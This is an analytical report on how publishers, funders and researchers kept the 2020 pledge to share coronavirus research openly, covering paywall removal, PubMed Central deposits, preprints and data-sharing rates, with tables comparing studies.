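Once publishers had found their coronavirus papers, they could remove the paywall from each article on their own sites. Springer Nature told Waltman and colleagues that it did this for its research articles, without an open licence or a charge to authors. Authors or their funders normally pay a fee for open access in a subscription journal, so the company gave up both that fee and income from readers. The Royal Society instead published its coronavirus articles under a Creative Commons licence, a standard, permanent public licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a work if they credit its authors. Hindawi, which had no paywalls to remove, waived its author fees on coronavirus research for the first 12 months.

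A doctor who wants one article needs only a web page that is free to read, but a researcher who wants to search 50,000 articles with software needs copies in one place, in a machine-readable format, and permission to process them. Publishers can provide all this by depositing full texts in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive, with a suitable licence. The archive's Open Access Subset contains articles that users may download in bulk and reuse. Articles outside the subset can still be free to read there.

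### The March 2020 agreement

On 13 March 2020, the science advisers of a dozen countries, including the United States, asked publishers to immediately put their coronavirus papers, and any available data behind them, into PubMed Central and similar public repositories. Compliance was voluntary. By mid-March, more than 30 publishers had announced they would make these papers free to read, and Wellcome supported this agreement as well as the Joint Statement. According to the National Library of Medicine's *PMC COVID-19 Collection*, more than 50 publishers and scholarly societies eventually took part.

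Many coronavirus papers were already free to read before the March agreement. Some publishers had begun making theirs free in January, and Elsevier opened its coronavirus articles and book chapters in February. The agreement mainly added a shared archive and terms that allowed reuse, neither of which the Joint Statement had required.

The National Library of Medicine relaxed its usual rules to take in papers quickly. Its *PMC COVID-19 Collection FAQ* explains that the Library accepted individual articles, papers published online ahead of a journal issue and, if no other format was ready, a PDF alone. It also took deposits from publishers that had no formal agreement with the archive. Some publishers sent older work on SARS and on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. Publishers decided which articles to send, so a paper missing from the collection was not necessarily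 behind a paywall.

By 1 May, the collection held about 46,000 articles that publishers had deposited or licensed for text mining (Price, 2020, *NLM Leverages Data, Text Mining to Sharpen COVID-19 Research Databases*). It passed 100,000 in December (Price, 2020, *The COVID-19 Initiative in PubMed Central Reaches 100K Articles*) and 350,000 by June 2023. About a third of the articles had a Creative Commons licence. Publishers supplied the rest under custom terms that allowed access, reuse or both only until the public health emergency ended.

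One early use of the archive was the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19). The Semantic Scholar team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, built it with several partners to hold the full text of as many coronavirus papers as possible. The National Library of Medicine supplied more than 10,000 articles early on, hoping that artificial intelligence researchers would find new ways to extract answers about the virus from them. Elsevier sent the Allen Institute daily updates. Making articles free to read on publishers' websites would not by itself have given anyone permission to build such a dataset.

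### How many papers anyone could read

Estimates of the share of COVID-19 papers that were free to read vary. *Open Access of COVID-19-related publications in the first quarter of 2020* (Arrizabalaga, Otaegui and colleagues, 2020) found the highest share, 97% of the early papers in PubMed. A larger PubMed count, *Tracking Openness and Topic Evolution of COVID-19 Publications January 2020-March 2021* (San Torcuato, Bautista-Puig and colleagues, 2022), found 94%. The two evaluations of the Joint Statement found somewhat lower shares.

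| Count | Papers counted | Share accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Arrizabalaga and colleagues | About 5,600 in PubMed, first quarter of 2020 | 97% |
| San Torcuato and colleagues | About 95,000 in PubMed, January 2020 to March 2021 | 94% |
| Waltman and colleagues | About 150,000 articles, conference papers and book chapters in all fields, January 2020 to April 2021 | About 90% |
| Chiarelli and colleagues, all papers | About 153,000 journal publications in all fields, 2020 and 2021 | 86% |
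| Chiarelli and colleagues, signatories | The part of those 153,000 that they could link to a signatory | 92% |
| Chiarelli and colleagues, others | The part that they could establish had no such link | 82% |

These figures are compatible because each describes a different set of papers. PubMed covers mainly medicine, while both evaluations also included social science and engineering, where publishers may have searched less thoroughly for relevant papers. The figures are also lower in counts that run later into the pandemic, perhaps because publishers made less effort over time.

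One estimate, an earlier count of 68% cited by San Torcuato and colleagues, falls well outside this range. It comes from Dimensions, a database that covers all fields. Waltman and colleagues also used Dimensions but found 90%, so the choice of database can't fully explain the difference. They counted only items with an abstract, which excludes many editorials and news pieces and may account for part of the gap. Their method is also closer to the promise, which covered only peer-reviewed research.

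The 86% reported by Chiarelli and colleagues combines 46% that were open access and 40% that were free to read. They could determine signatory status for only 37% of journal publications, so the comparison between 92% for signatories and 82% for non-signatories covers only those. About 90% of that group was accessible overall, which suggests that the remaining papers were a little less accessible. The ten-point gap doesn't measure the statement's effect, because signatories' research on similar diseases was already more accessible than non-signatories' before the pandemic.

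The signatories came close to making every paper free, at 92%. The counts are weak evidence of whether they did so immediately, as promised, because they record whether a paper was free when the database last checked it, which could be months after publication. They also include some papers that authors, rather than publishers, made free. A paywalled article counts as open if an author uploads a copy to a university repository.

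### Why five publishers mattered most

Free-to-read articles in subscription journals are the best evidence of what publishers did in response to the emergency, because unlocking an article is usually a deliberate decision. Open access journals would have published their coronavirus papers openly anyway, so signing the pledge changed nothing for their readers.

Chiarelli and colleagues found that 35% of the coronavirus papers in signatory journals were free to read without being open access, compared with 14% of papers from non-signatories. When they left out the five largest publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley), the signatories' share fell to 7%. Those five companies therefore did most of the temporary unlocking, with little from the dozens of other journals and publishers on Wellcome's list. Fully open access journals published 58% of the non-signatories'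 papers, compared with 38% of the signatories'.

(The free-to-read share for all papers, 40%, is higher than the share for either group. Either such articles were more common among the papers whose status the evaluators could not determine, or the two calculations define the category differently.)

Unlocked articles made up 68% of the accessible papers in PubMed in the first quarter of 2020. Their share fell to about 45% in the count to March 2021, as more authors published in open access journals, but they were still the largest category. San Torcuato and colleagues also found that 42% of the accessible papers had no licence. Anyone could read those papers, but a health ministry that wanted to translate and distribute one would have had to ask the publisher for permission.

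A pledge to make articles free to read needed the agreement of only five companies to have most of its effect. Most of the temporary access therefore also depended on what those companies decided to do afterwards.

### The argument over a time limit

Publishers defended temporary access as a proportionate response to an emergency. One told Chiarelli and colleagues that opening its coronavirus papers did not mean it would open everything else, because "it's not that simple". The publisher said it would keep moving towards open publishing at a pace it could manage.

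Subscription journals fund editing and peer review by selling access, so an article that neither readers nor authors pay for brings in no direct revenue. A company can absorb that loss on one subject for a limited time. A time limit also let publishers act within days, without negotiating fees with authors or funders. Two-thirds of the articles in the Library's archive came on emergency-only terms, and the Library might have lost many of them if it had insisted on Creative Commons licences.

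Critics replied that research on the virus would still be needed when the emergency was over. Robert Terry, who manages part of WHO's research programme on tropical diseases, warned at a European Commission conference that much of the material would "go back behind the paywall". He thought people should begin planning for this, according to Research Professional News' *Removal of paywalls on scientific research*. In *VOICES*, a set of slides on an international study of openness in the pandemic, Alperin is particularly concerned about Long Covid, the persistent illness some patients develop. Early findings on it remain important long after the emergency.

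The critics also objected to leaving the decision with publishers. Lemke, Dorsch and Peters (2023), in *Post-pandemic changes in the adoption of OA models*, point out that readers cannot see how long free access will last or what criteria apply. *Openness, Integrity, Inclusion, and Innovation in Scholarly Communication*, written in July 2021, argues that only a Creative Commons licence at the time of publication solves the problem.

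The critics have the better argument about what medicine needs, since patients and researchers still need papers after an emergency ends. But a publisher that restored its paywall after the outbreak kept its promise, so the critics' objection is mostly to the terms of the pledge. *Openness, Integrity, Inclusion, and Innovation in Scholarly Communication* reports that publishers were already moving papers behind subscription barriers in mid-2021, and Chiarelli and colleagues wrote in June 2022 that some free-to-read articles had gone back behind paywalls. WHO's emergency was still in force on both dates, so any signatory that did this broke its promise. Neither work names a publisher or gives a number.

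### When the emergency ended

WHO declared the emergency over on 5 May 2023, which supplied the end date that the Joint Statement had left undefined. The custom licences in PubMed Central then began to expire. Chiarelli and colleagues had expected that most free-to-read articles under publishers' copyright would eventually return to subscription-only access.

That did not happen, at least in the archive. The Library asked each publisher what it would allow from then on, and its list of 57 publishers and journals shows three outcomes for articles whose terms applied only during the emergency.

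| After the emergency | Publishers and journals |
|---|---|
| Free to read in the archive, and reusable | Elsevier, Springer Nature, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Science* journals, *PNAS* and 37 others |
| Free to read in the archive, but no longer in the reuse subset | Wiley, Taylor & Francis, Sage, Oxford University Press, Cambridge University Press, Wolters Kluwer and seven others |
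| Removed from the archive | The American Chemical Society and the *BMJ* |

All five of the largest publishers left their articles in the archive for people to read, though three of them ended bulk reuse. *The State of Bronze Open Access in Web of Science* (Lemke and Peters, 2025) cites a notice from the archive that about 50,000 articles left the reuse subset and about 1,500 of these were also removed from the archive. Publishers had supplied roughly 230,000 articles on emergency-only terms, so about a fifth lost their reuse rights and fewer than one in a hundred were removed.

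People who mine the literature with software lost more than ordinary readers did. In August 2023, the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Update on Access to Coronavirus-Related Articles in PubMed Central (PMC) COVID-19 Collection* told anyone who had built a dataset from the archive to update it, because permission to reuse the listed articles had expired. Expired permissions can make a collection like CORD-19 less useful, because its value depends on being nearly complete and on letting researchers repeat one another's analyses on the same texts.

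An article removed from PubMed Central may still be free on the publisher's own site. This is more likely for the *BMJ* than for the American Chemical Society. Lemke and Peters calculate that since 2000 the *BMJ*'s parent company has made 27% of its publications free to read on its own site without a licence, while the chemical society has done so for 1%. A publisher can also charge for an article on its own site while a free copy remains in PubMed Central.

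For this reason, nobody can work out from the Library's lists how many paywalls publishers restored. The slides from *VOICES* state that many articles "later" went behind paywalls but give no count. Lemke and colleagues compared the status of 191,117 coronavirus articles in April 2022 and April 2023 and found that the free-to-read category had shrunk by about 6%. The category with no free version also shrank, while the categories for open access journals and repository copies grew. Some articles had probably moved from temporary to permanent access, and publishers may have put others behind paywalls. Both dates were before the emergency ended, so the comparison cannot show what publishers did when their promise ran out.

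In August 2026 the Library's list of publishers' terms was still online, as was Elsevier's *Novel Coronavirus Information Center* (2020). Elsevier has promised to keep its coronavirus papers free for reading and text mining only if they were published before about July 2023. The company says that PubMed Central may keep its copies permanently under the original licences. But Elsevier decides how long the center stays active, and a usage notice at the foot of the same page permits reuse only "for as long as the COVID-19 resource center remains active".

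## Posting papers before peer review

The signatories of the Joint Statement promised to help ensure that coronavirus findings appeared before journal publication, either as preprints or on platforms that publish papers before reviewing them, but for most papers this did not happen. A publisher could remove a paywall on its own, but it needed the authors' agreement to post a draft. Journals told authors that a preprint would not hurt their chances of acceptance and often urged them to post one, but hardly any required it.

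### Removing the risk

Journals that signed the pledge promised not to reject findings because they had already been posted, a fear that dated from the Ingelfinger rule. This removed one risk of posting early, but it gave authors who posted no advantage over those who didn't, and other risks remained. A rival might build on the results first, and any mistake would be public before a reviewer could catch it.

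Journals seem to have kept their promise not to reject papers for having been posted as preprints. *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* (Rzayeva, 2023) surveyed 673 researchers in the summer of 2021 who had posted coronavirus preprints the year before. By then 87% had submitted the paper to a journal, and journals had published 62% of those submissions. Of the 224 authors still waiting, 31% said a journal had rejected the paper. The main reasons they gave were low quality and poor fit with the journal, not earlier posting. The survey covered only people who had posted preprints, so it does not show how many others held back because they still expected a rejection.

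Researchers who were reluctant to post papers before peer review had some reason for caution. They do not know which journal will accept their paper, and after a rejection they may have to try one that has not signed such a pledge. This problem was serious during the Zika epidemic but mattered much less in 2020, when far more publishers had signed.

### How many papers had a preprint

Waltman and colleagues found preprints for only 5% of the roughly 150,000 peer-reviewed coronavirus papers published up to April 2021, though they think the true share is a little higher. Chiarelli and colleagues, who counted to the end of 2021, compared signatories with non-signatories.

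| Papers counted | Share with an earlier preprint |
|---|---|
| All peer-reviewed papers (Waltman and colleagues) | 5% |
| Papers in signatory journals (Chiarelli and colleagues) | 12% |
| Papers with a signatory funder or institution (Chiarelli and colleagues) | Almost 20% |
| Papers with no signatory involved (Chiarelli and colleagues) | 5% |

The two signatory groups overlap, because a Wellcome-funded paper in a Springer Nature journal belongs to both. Chiarelli and colleagues found about 160,000 journal publications and 38,000 preprints, or 186,000 works after removing duplicates. About 12,000 works therefore appeared in both forms, which is 7% of all the journal publications. This is well below the signatories' rates because the evaluators could not classify most of the papers, and the unclassified ones were evidently less often posted as preprints.

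Waltman and colleagues put the number of preprints at about 40,000 by April 2021, but only about 7,500 journal papers (5% of 150,000) had a preprint version, so most of the preprints had not yet appeared in a journal. Even in the later count by Chiarelli and colleagues, journals had published 47% of the coronavirus preprints on bioRxiv, 39% of those on medRxiv, 32% on arXiv and 18% on SSRN, a server used mostly by social scientists.

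Some of the rest were still in peer review, and others would never be submitted to a journal. Of the 86 authors in Rzayeva's survey who had not submitted their paper anywhere, about a quarter had decided not to. One had only wanted to alert the public and the authorities to the value of contact tracing, and another had no money for publication fees.

Even if journals had eventually published every remaining preprint, papers with a preprint would have made up only about 22% of the total, and the pledge would still not have been met.

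The share of papers posted as preprints is a fair measure of how well the pledge was kept, but it understates how useful preprints were at the start. According to Rzayeva, coronavirus preprints outnumbered journal papers in the first months of the pandemic. An interviewee told Chiarelli and colleagues that government advisers regularly reviewed preprints, and WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control cited them. Most of the 150,000 papers appeared after the journals had caught up, when preprints mattered less.

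### Why some groups posted more

The emergency made authors more willing to post preprints, whether or not they had any connection with the pledge. In one comparison, Chiarelli and colleagues found that 11% of signatories' coronavirus papers had a preprint, against 2% of signatories' papers on other respiratory viruses. For non-signatories, the figures were 5% and 1%. Both groups were about five times as likely to post coronavirus papers as papers on the other viruses, and signatories were about twice as likely as non-signatories to post on either subject.

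That second difference probably has more to do with who signed than with what they did afterwards. A research institution told the evaluators that preprints had "really taken off within our community, even before the pandemic", but many clinicians had no suitable server until medRxiv opened shortly before the pandemic. Two-thirds of the authors in Rzayeva's survey had never posted a preprint before 2020.

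In Rzayeva's survey of preprint authors, 86% said they posted to share their work early and quickly, 64% to make it openly available and 31% to get more feedback. Of those who submitted to a journal, 53% had posted the preprint first and 35% did both at the same time, which fits the wish for speed. Only 7% of the people invited took part, and those enthusiastic about preprints may well have been more likely to respond.

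Most researchers who did not post preprints presumably also wanted their findings to reach people quickly. Without a survey, it is difficult to say whether they feared errors, distrusted the journals' assurances or never thought of posting. Each reason would call for a different remedy, and the promise that posting a preprint would not pre-empt journal publication helps with only one.

### Encouragement and one requirement

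The publishers that described their policies to Waltman and colleagues encouraged preprints. Hindawi and the Royal Society strongly encouraged authors to post them, and several Royal Society journals let authors submit a paper while posting it on bioRxiv. Springer Nature told authors it expected them to share preprints immediately, and it also encouraged authors whose papers it rejected without review to share them. It offered a service, In Review, that posts a paper on the Research Square server while the journal's reviewers are reading it.

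Small practical obstacles still made it harder to post preprints. PLOS would post a paper on bioRxiv if its author agreed, but it had no such link to medRxiv and did not plan to add one until 2022. PLOS therefore could not automatically send much of the research covered by the Joint Statement to the right server, because medical papers on the coronavirus belonged mostly on medRxiv. By the time of the 2022 evaluation, medRxiv held about 17,000 preprints on the virus, compared with about 5,000 on bioRxiv.

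*eLife* went furthest, making preprints the default for all research submissions in March 2020. Since July 2021 it has reviewed only papers already on a preprint server, and it helps authors post a preprint during submission if they haven't already. This requirement gives authors a stronger reason to post preprints than any assurance could.

F1000 Research, another signatory, met the promise through its publishing model. Its platforms publish an article after basic checks and then invite reviewers, so every paper is public before peer review. They published 364 coronavirus articles up to April 2021, and about half had passed review when Waltman and colleagues checked. For articles that passed, review typically took two to three months, so readers could see them roughly that much earlier than if the platforms had waited for review.

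Chiarelli and colleagues found no signatory that required preprints, so they must have missed or discounted *eLife*, which requires them for all its research, not just coronavirus work. Their general point still holds, because most publishers and funders referred the evaluators to existing policies, such as an assurance that posting was allowed. The evaluators thought that fully meeting the promise would ideally have required a mandate.

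Besides the reluctance to take full responsibility that RoRI found, competition probably helps explain why so few journals tried requiring preprints. A journal that insists on a preprint may lose papers to one that doesn't. A common rule would have removed that worry. The Joint Statement had already brought most of the large publishers together, but nobody proposed using it to set such a rule.

Both evaluations favour requirements in a future emergency. Chiarelli and colleagues suggest making a preprint a condition of funding, or of acceptance by a journal, for research relevant to the crisis. If journals apply the condition only at acceptance, an author can comply by posting a paper that has already been through months of review. *eLife* applies its rule before review, when a preprint saves the most time.

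### Funders' rules since 2025

Two large funders of biomedical research have since adopted their own preprint rules. One is the Gates Foundation, which signed the Joint Statement. Since 1 January 2025, its *Open Access Policy* has required grant holders to publish their manuscripts as preprints "as soon as possible and to the extent feasible", under a licence that allows reuse. The policy applies to all the research the foundation funds, whether or not an emergency has been declared. The foundation reviews compliance continuously and contacts authors who have not complied, which is more than any signatory reported doing for preprints in 2020.

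The rule has two weaknesses. Grant holders decide for themselves whether ethical, safety or "other legitimate concerns" make a preprint inappropriate. Those who never posted one should instead deposit the journal's accepted version in an open repository, according to the Gates Foundation's *Understanding the Open Access Policy* (2026), but readers then get free access only after peer review, months later than with a preprint. The foundation's newsletter, *Unlocked Issue 7* (2025), offers the same fallback to authors who "cannot" post a preprint, and asks everyone else to post one by the time they submit to a journal.

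The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that employs biomedical scientists, is not on Wellcome's list of signatories but has a firmer policy. *Immediate Access To Research*, which covers articles that HHMI scientists submit from 1 January 2026, requires them to post preprints of research articles to which their laboratories made a major contribution. HHMI wants both the first draft and the revised version posted.

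Michele Avissar-Whiting, who directs HHMI's open science strategy, told SPARC, a coalition of libraries that promotes open access, that HHMI also wants to use preprints as evidence when it assesses researchers. Worry about credit has made scientists hold back results since long before the coronavirus, but they have less reason to wait for a journal if a preprint counts towards their next appointment.

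Avissar-Whiting also said that before the rule, HHMI's scientists were already posting about half of their articles as preprints, compared with 13% across the life sciences. Researchers at a supportive institution will evidently post often without a requirement. Still, about half of HHMI's articles had no preprint, even though the institution has plenty of money and clearly favors open research.

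There is little evidence so far of what the new rules have achieved. F1000 runs VeriXiv, a preprint server built for Gates-funded research. F1000's *VeriXiv’s role in shaping preprint publishing* reports that the server published 442 preprints in 2025, 34% of all Gates-funded preprints, which implies a total of about 1,300. Calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of Gates-funded papers that had no preprint. HHMI's rule is too recent to judge.

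### Errors in unreviewed papers

Medical editors had warned before the pandemic that unreviewed findings could mislead the press and harm patients. A preprint posted on bioRxiv on 31 January 2020, the day of the Joint Statement, was an example. It claimed to have found similarities between the new coronavirus and HIV, and suggested that people might have engineered the virus. Alperin, Shores and colleagues (2024) recount in *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* that scientists quickly challenged the claim and that the preprint was gone within two days. By then it had spread through news outlets, podcasts and social media.

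The preprint had passed bioRxiv's normal screening. Staff at bioRxiv and medRxiv check that a manuscript is complete and not plagiarised, and expert volunteers look for unscientific claims and biosecurity risks. Neither group checks whether the conclusions are right. During the pandemic, the two servers added stricter checks for coronavirus papers to keep out results that could cause harm. They stopped accepting papers that predicted treatments for COVID-19 from computer models alone.

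Rzayeva summarises the results of several groups that have compared preprints with the journal versions of the same papers. Brierley and colleagues found major changes in 17% of abstracts from early in the pandemic and minor ones in more than half. Zeraatkar and colleagues compared methods and key results and found "no compelling evidence" that the preprints were less trustworthy. Janda and colleagues reported that most clinical studies on medRxiv reached the same overall conclusions in their journal versions.

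These comparisons are reassuring, but they cover only preprints that later appeared in journals. Those that never do probably include the worst, and a doctor reading a new preprint cannot know whether a journal will publish it.

Some advocates hoped that readers would do part of the reviewers' work by commenting on preprints. In Rzayeva's survey, 53% of authors received feedback on their preprint, but only a quarter of them called it detailed. More than half of the feedback came privately, mostly by email, so other readers could not see it. Members of the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative backed two services that organised public reviews of preprints, but Waltman and colleagues consider such efforts small and experimental.

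Among all the authors surveyed, 10% made major changes to their results section because of a journal's reviewers or editors, compared with 2% because of comments on the preprint. The gap may partly reflect that authors feel freer to ignore a stranger's email than a reviewer's report, rather than only the quality of the advice. Even so, peer review appears to improve a noticeable minority of papers.

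Peer review also misses errors. Chiarelli and colleagues list prominent journals' retractions of incorrect coronavirus findings among the drawbacks of faster review. A retracted paper may do more damage than a bad preprint because readers had better reason to trust it. But the number of retractions can't show whether journals or preprints are safer, because a false preprint can stay online without anyone withdrawing it.

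On balance, the objection supports screening, clear warnings and exceptions for papers that could directly harm patients. It is a much weaker argument for letting authors withhold ordinary coronavirus papers until a journal was ready to publish them.

### Preprints after the pandemic

Alperin and colleagues found that the number of preprints on nine servers rose steadily during the pandemic and kept rising after the emergency ended, through the end of 2023, when their count stopped. This matches what authors had planned. In Rzayeva's survey, 83% planned to post at least some of their future work, as did 78% of those who had first posted during the pandemic. But preprints remain the exception in the life sciences, going by HHMI's figure of 13%.

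Journalists have turned away from preprints since 2021. Alperin and colleagues tracked 92 English-language news outlets and calculated how often each kind of research would have appeared if pre-pandemic trends had continued. In January 2021, preprints made up 4.5% of the outlets' mentions of research, nearly twice the expected share. By the end of 2023, the share was 2.1%, compared with an expected 3.5%, and the outlets mentioned 68% fewer preprints than the earlier trend predicted.

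Mentions of journal papers fell too, by 35%, so reporters may have been covering less research of every kind. Alperin and colleagues think bad experiences with coronavirus preprints also made reporters more careful. In earlier interviews, health and science journalists had told members of the team that they worried about spreading misinformation. This caution should limit the damage from false preprints, but fewer people may hear about important ones.

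## Sharing the underlying data

Readers need the data behind a paper to check its conclusions, and researchers need them to pool several studies. The Joint Statement's promise on sharing covered both interim and final data. Many authors added a note about their data, but few put the data where others could get them. Data sharing was the least well kept of the promises that anyone has measured.

### From a statement to usable data

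People use "data sharing" to mean at least four things, and published rates differ partly because researchers counted different ones. An author can write a data availability statement, which may say only that the data are unavailable. An author can offer data on request and then decide who gets them. An author can also deposit the data in a repository and no longer make that decision. Other people may still be unable to use the files unless the author has explained the variables, chosen a common format and attached a licence.

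McGuinness and Sheppard (2021), in *A descriptive analysis of the data availability statements accompanying medRxiv preprints*, sorted the statements into eight levels, from data the preprint authors would not release to data in an unrestricted repository. They counted only the top two levels as open: data in such a repository, and data in the paper and its supplements. They counted data available on request as closed, along with data the preprint authors said they would post later.

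They applied this scale to 3,938 preprints on all medical subjects, posted between June 2019 and May 2020. medRxiv requires a statement from every author, so all the preprints had one, but only 23% described open data. The largest group offered data on request. Some authors evidently treated the question as a formality. One answered "YES", and another wrote, "I promise all data referred to in the manuscript are available."

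In earlier studies cited by McGuinness and Sheppard, most authors who had offered to send data on request did not supply it when asked, and the chance of getting it fell as the paper aged. This was nonetheless the usual offer in coronavirus research. Larrègue, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, in *COVID-19*, a November 2020 post, used keywords to classify the data statements on medRxiv preprints and found the offer in 42.8% of those about the coronavirus. Nearly a fifth of these offers covered only "reasonable" requests. The share of coronavirus preprints offering data on request also rose during 2020, so authors were not becoming more open as the first rush passed.

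### How many papers came with data

The most direct way to measure sharing is to look for the data. Strčić, Čivljak and colleagues did this in *Open data and data sharing in articles about COVID-19* for 897 coronavirus preprints that appeared on medRxiv and bioRxiv in the first three months of 2020. The servers' web pages had an entry about data or code for 78% of the preprints, but only 26% of the manuscripts contained such a statement. Accessible data were reported for 283 preprints. Strčić and colleagues found raw data or code for 133 of these, which is 47% of those preprints and 15% of the whole sample.

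More than half of the claims therefore failed when someone checked them. This suggests that the 23% McGuinness and Sheppard found is too high, since they accepted, without checking, any statement that all the data were in the paper.

Checking thousands of papers by hand is too slow, so other researchers have used software that searches the text for signs of open data, such as the name of a repository. Collins and Alexander (2022), in *Reproducibility of COVID-19 pre-prints*, ran such a program on 3,500 coronavirus preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv between January 2020 and June 2021. It detected no sign of open data or open code in 74% of them. About 18% had open data, with or without code, and another 7% had code alone. The proportions varied from month to month without lasting improvement.

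The program misses about a quarter of the open datasets that a human reader would find, and it occasionally reports one that doesn't exist. Correcting for both errors would raise the 18% to only a little over 20%. A larger problem is that the program does not count data that other people had already published. Early in the pandemic, many researchers used official case counts, which anyone could download. Larrègue and colleagues found that 18.2% of coronavirus preprints on medRxiv relied on such public data. Some of the papers that Collins and Alexander recorded as closed contained no original data to share.

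The largest count covers journal articles. In *COVID-19-related research data availability and quality according to the FAIR principles*, Sofi-Mahmudi, Raittio and colleagues (2024) used software to search 257,341 full texts published between January 2020 and April 2023, and found shared data in 8.1%. This figure understates how often researchers with data shared them, because the total includes reviews and letters, many of which contain no new data. But all the articles were open access, and researchers who publish open access might be expected to share data more often than most.

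| Study | Papers examined | What counted as sharing | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuinness and Sheppard | 3,938 medRxiv preprints on all subjects, June 2019 to May 2020 | The statement described open data | 23% |
| Collins and Alexander | 3,500 coronavirus preprints, January 2020 to June 2021 | Software found signs of open data | 18% |
| Strčić and colleagues | 897 coronavirus preprints, January to March 2020 | The researchers found raw data or code | 15% |
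| Sofi-Mahmudi and colleagues | 257,341 coronavirus articles, January 2020 to April 2023 | Software found shared data | 8.1% |

Sofi-Mahmudi and colleagues then asked how usable the shared data were. Of the 20,873 articles with shared data, 8,015 used a general-purpose repository. Screening left 6,180 links to a study's own data, of which 480 were dead or led to an empty page. The remaining 5,700 amount to about 2% of all the articles. The share of articles with working data is higher than this, because the researchers left out specialist archives and supplementary files at this stage.

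A program scored each of the 5,700 deposits against the FAIR principles, a widely used standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. The program checks for features such as a permanent identifier, a machine-readable description and a licence. The average score was 9.4 out of 22.

The score depended mostly on where the authors had put their files. Deposits on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, averaged 4.5, while those in Harvard Dataverse, an archive built for research data, averaged 15.8. GitHub held more than a third of the deposits. An automated score cannot measure whether a dataset is complete or correct, and a patient reader might have little trouble using a low-scoring one. Still, journals and funders could probably improve shared data easily by steering authors to a research data archive,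 which would provide most of these features with little extra work for the authors.

### Signatories and other researchers

The 2022 evaluation of the Joint Statement seems at first to show much more data sharing among signatories. Chiarelli and colleagues report that 42% to 45% of coronavirus papers had a data availability statement, whether or not a signatory was involved. Among papers with a statement, 22% to 24% of those associated with signatories named a repository, compared with just under 5% of the others.

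Those percentages leave out the majority of papers, which had no statement. If 44% of papers have a statement and 24% of the statements name a repository, only about 11% of all papers name one. *Understanding the impact of the COVID-19 open sharing statement* (Vignola-Gagné, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the technical report behind the evaluation, gives the shares of all papers directly. The third column in the table below is the last column divided by the second.

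| Coronavirus papers, 2020 and 2021 | Had a statement | Statements that named a repository | All papers that named a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory funder | 44% | 24% | 11% |
| Signatory institution | 42% | 22% | 9% |
| Signatory journal | 45% | 14% | 6% |
| No signatory involved | 44% | 5% | 2% |

The range of 22% to 24% evidently covers only papers with a signatory funder or institution. Papers in signatory journals, by far the largest group at about 48,000, had a rate of 14%. One in sixteen of all papers in signatory journals had data in a named repository.

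These rates are probably too low. The software recognised only 62% of data availability statements and searched only for repositories on a prepared list. When Vignola-Gagné and colleagues read 50 papers from each group by hand, they found a named deposit in 30% of papers with a signatory funder, 20% with a signatory institution, 8% in signatory journals and 6% with no signatory. They urge great caution about all the percentages, but consider it well established that signatories shared data more often than others.

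The hand count supports the claim that researchers with signatory funders or institutions shared more data. It supports the same claim about journals only weakly, because four of 50 papers in signatory journals shared data (8%), compared with three of 50 in non-signatory journals (6%). The software count covered many more papers and found a wider gap between journals, 6% to 2%, but the evaluators had the full text of only 29% of the non-signatory papers and could not tell which group this favoured. The evidence of greater data sharing is therefore stronger for researchers with a signatory funder than for those who published in signatory journals. The evaluators could not establish whether the pledge had caused any of these differences.

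Asking authors for a data availability statement did little by itself to get data shared. Signatory journals outside the five largest publishers had a statement in 76% of their coronavirus papers, far more than any other group, but only 7% of their papers named a repository. Every medRxiv preprint had a statement, compared with 28% of coronavirus preprints on bioRxiv, but the shares that named a repository were similar, at 3.2% on medRxiv and 2.8% on bioRxiv.

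In the evaluation, preprints had fewer data deposits than journal articles, and some authors wrote that they would post their data soon. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues suggest that researchers may be used to preparing data for release only when they are finishing a paper for a journal. Under the Joint Statement, they should have prepared it earlier, because the pledge included interim data.

All these counts start from papers, so they miss any data that researchers released before writing one or sent privately to WHO or a health ministry. Nobody knows or can check how much of this sharing took place, so the promise to share interim data may have been kept better than the published rates suggest.

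### Coronavirus papers and other papers

The emergency made authors much more likely to post preprints, but it had no such clear effect on data sharing. Larrègue and colleagues compared the data-availability statements on 7,394 coronavirus preprints with those on 5,350 other medRxiv preprints from the same ten months. Data were offered only on request in 42.8% of the coronavirus statements, against 52% of the others. The coronavirus statements were slightly more likely to declare the data available, give a link or cite the use of public data, but only 11.2% declared the data available and 11.8% gave a link. Larrègue and colleagues concluded from these small differences that a pandemic alone does not transform scientific habits.

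Collins and Alexander compared coronavirus preprints with preprints from 2019 and found that, if anything, sharing had declined in medicine and biology. The share of preprints without open data or code rose from 75% to 79% on medRxiv and from 63% to 67% on bioRxiv. On arXiv it fell from 93% to 75%, but this may have little to do with openness, since many of arXiv's ordinary papers are in pure mathematics and theoretical physics, where there may be no data to share.

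Psychology did better. Gollwitzer, Nuding and colleagues (2024), in *How the pandemic affected psychological research*, matched each of 100 coronavirus articles from four leading psychology journals with an article on another subject from the same issue and one from three years earlier. The coronavirus studies were more likely to have openly available data, materials and code. The sample is small, and the coders agreed only moderately on what counted as open data. The result is still plausible, because psychologists had been campaigning for more open methods before the pandemic, and identifying details are easier to remove from an online survey than from a hospital record.

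### Clinical trials

The most valuable data from a clinical trial are the records of individual patients, stripped of names and other identifying details. Other researchers can use them to combine several small trials, or to see whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. Since January 2019, the journals that belong to ICMJE have expected researchers running new trials to state in a public registry whether they plan to share these records, though researchers may state that they will not.

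*COVID-19 trials* (Li, von Isenburg and colleagues, 2021) examined the data-sharing declarations of 924 coronavirus trials registered on the US site ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of June 2020. The organisers of 15.7% planned to share patient records, those of 47.6% did not, and the rest were undecided or had left the field blank. For only about 6% of all the trials, the organisers promised the records as soon as the results were published. Earlier surveys, not limited to the coronavirus, had found between 5.5% and 10.8% willing to share, so willingness may have increased somewhat.

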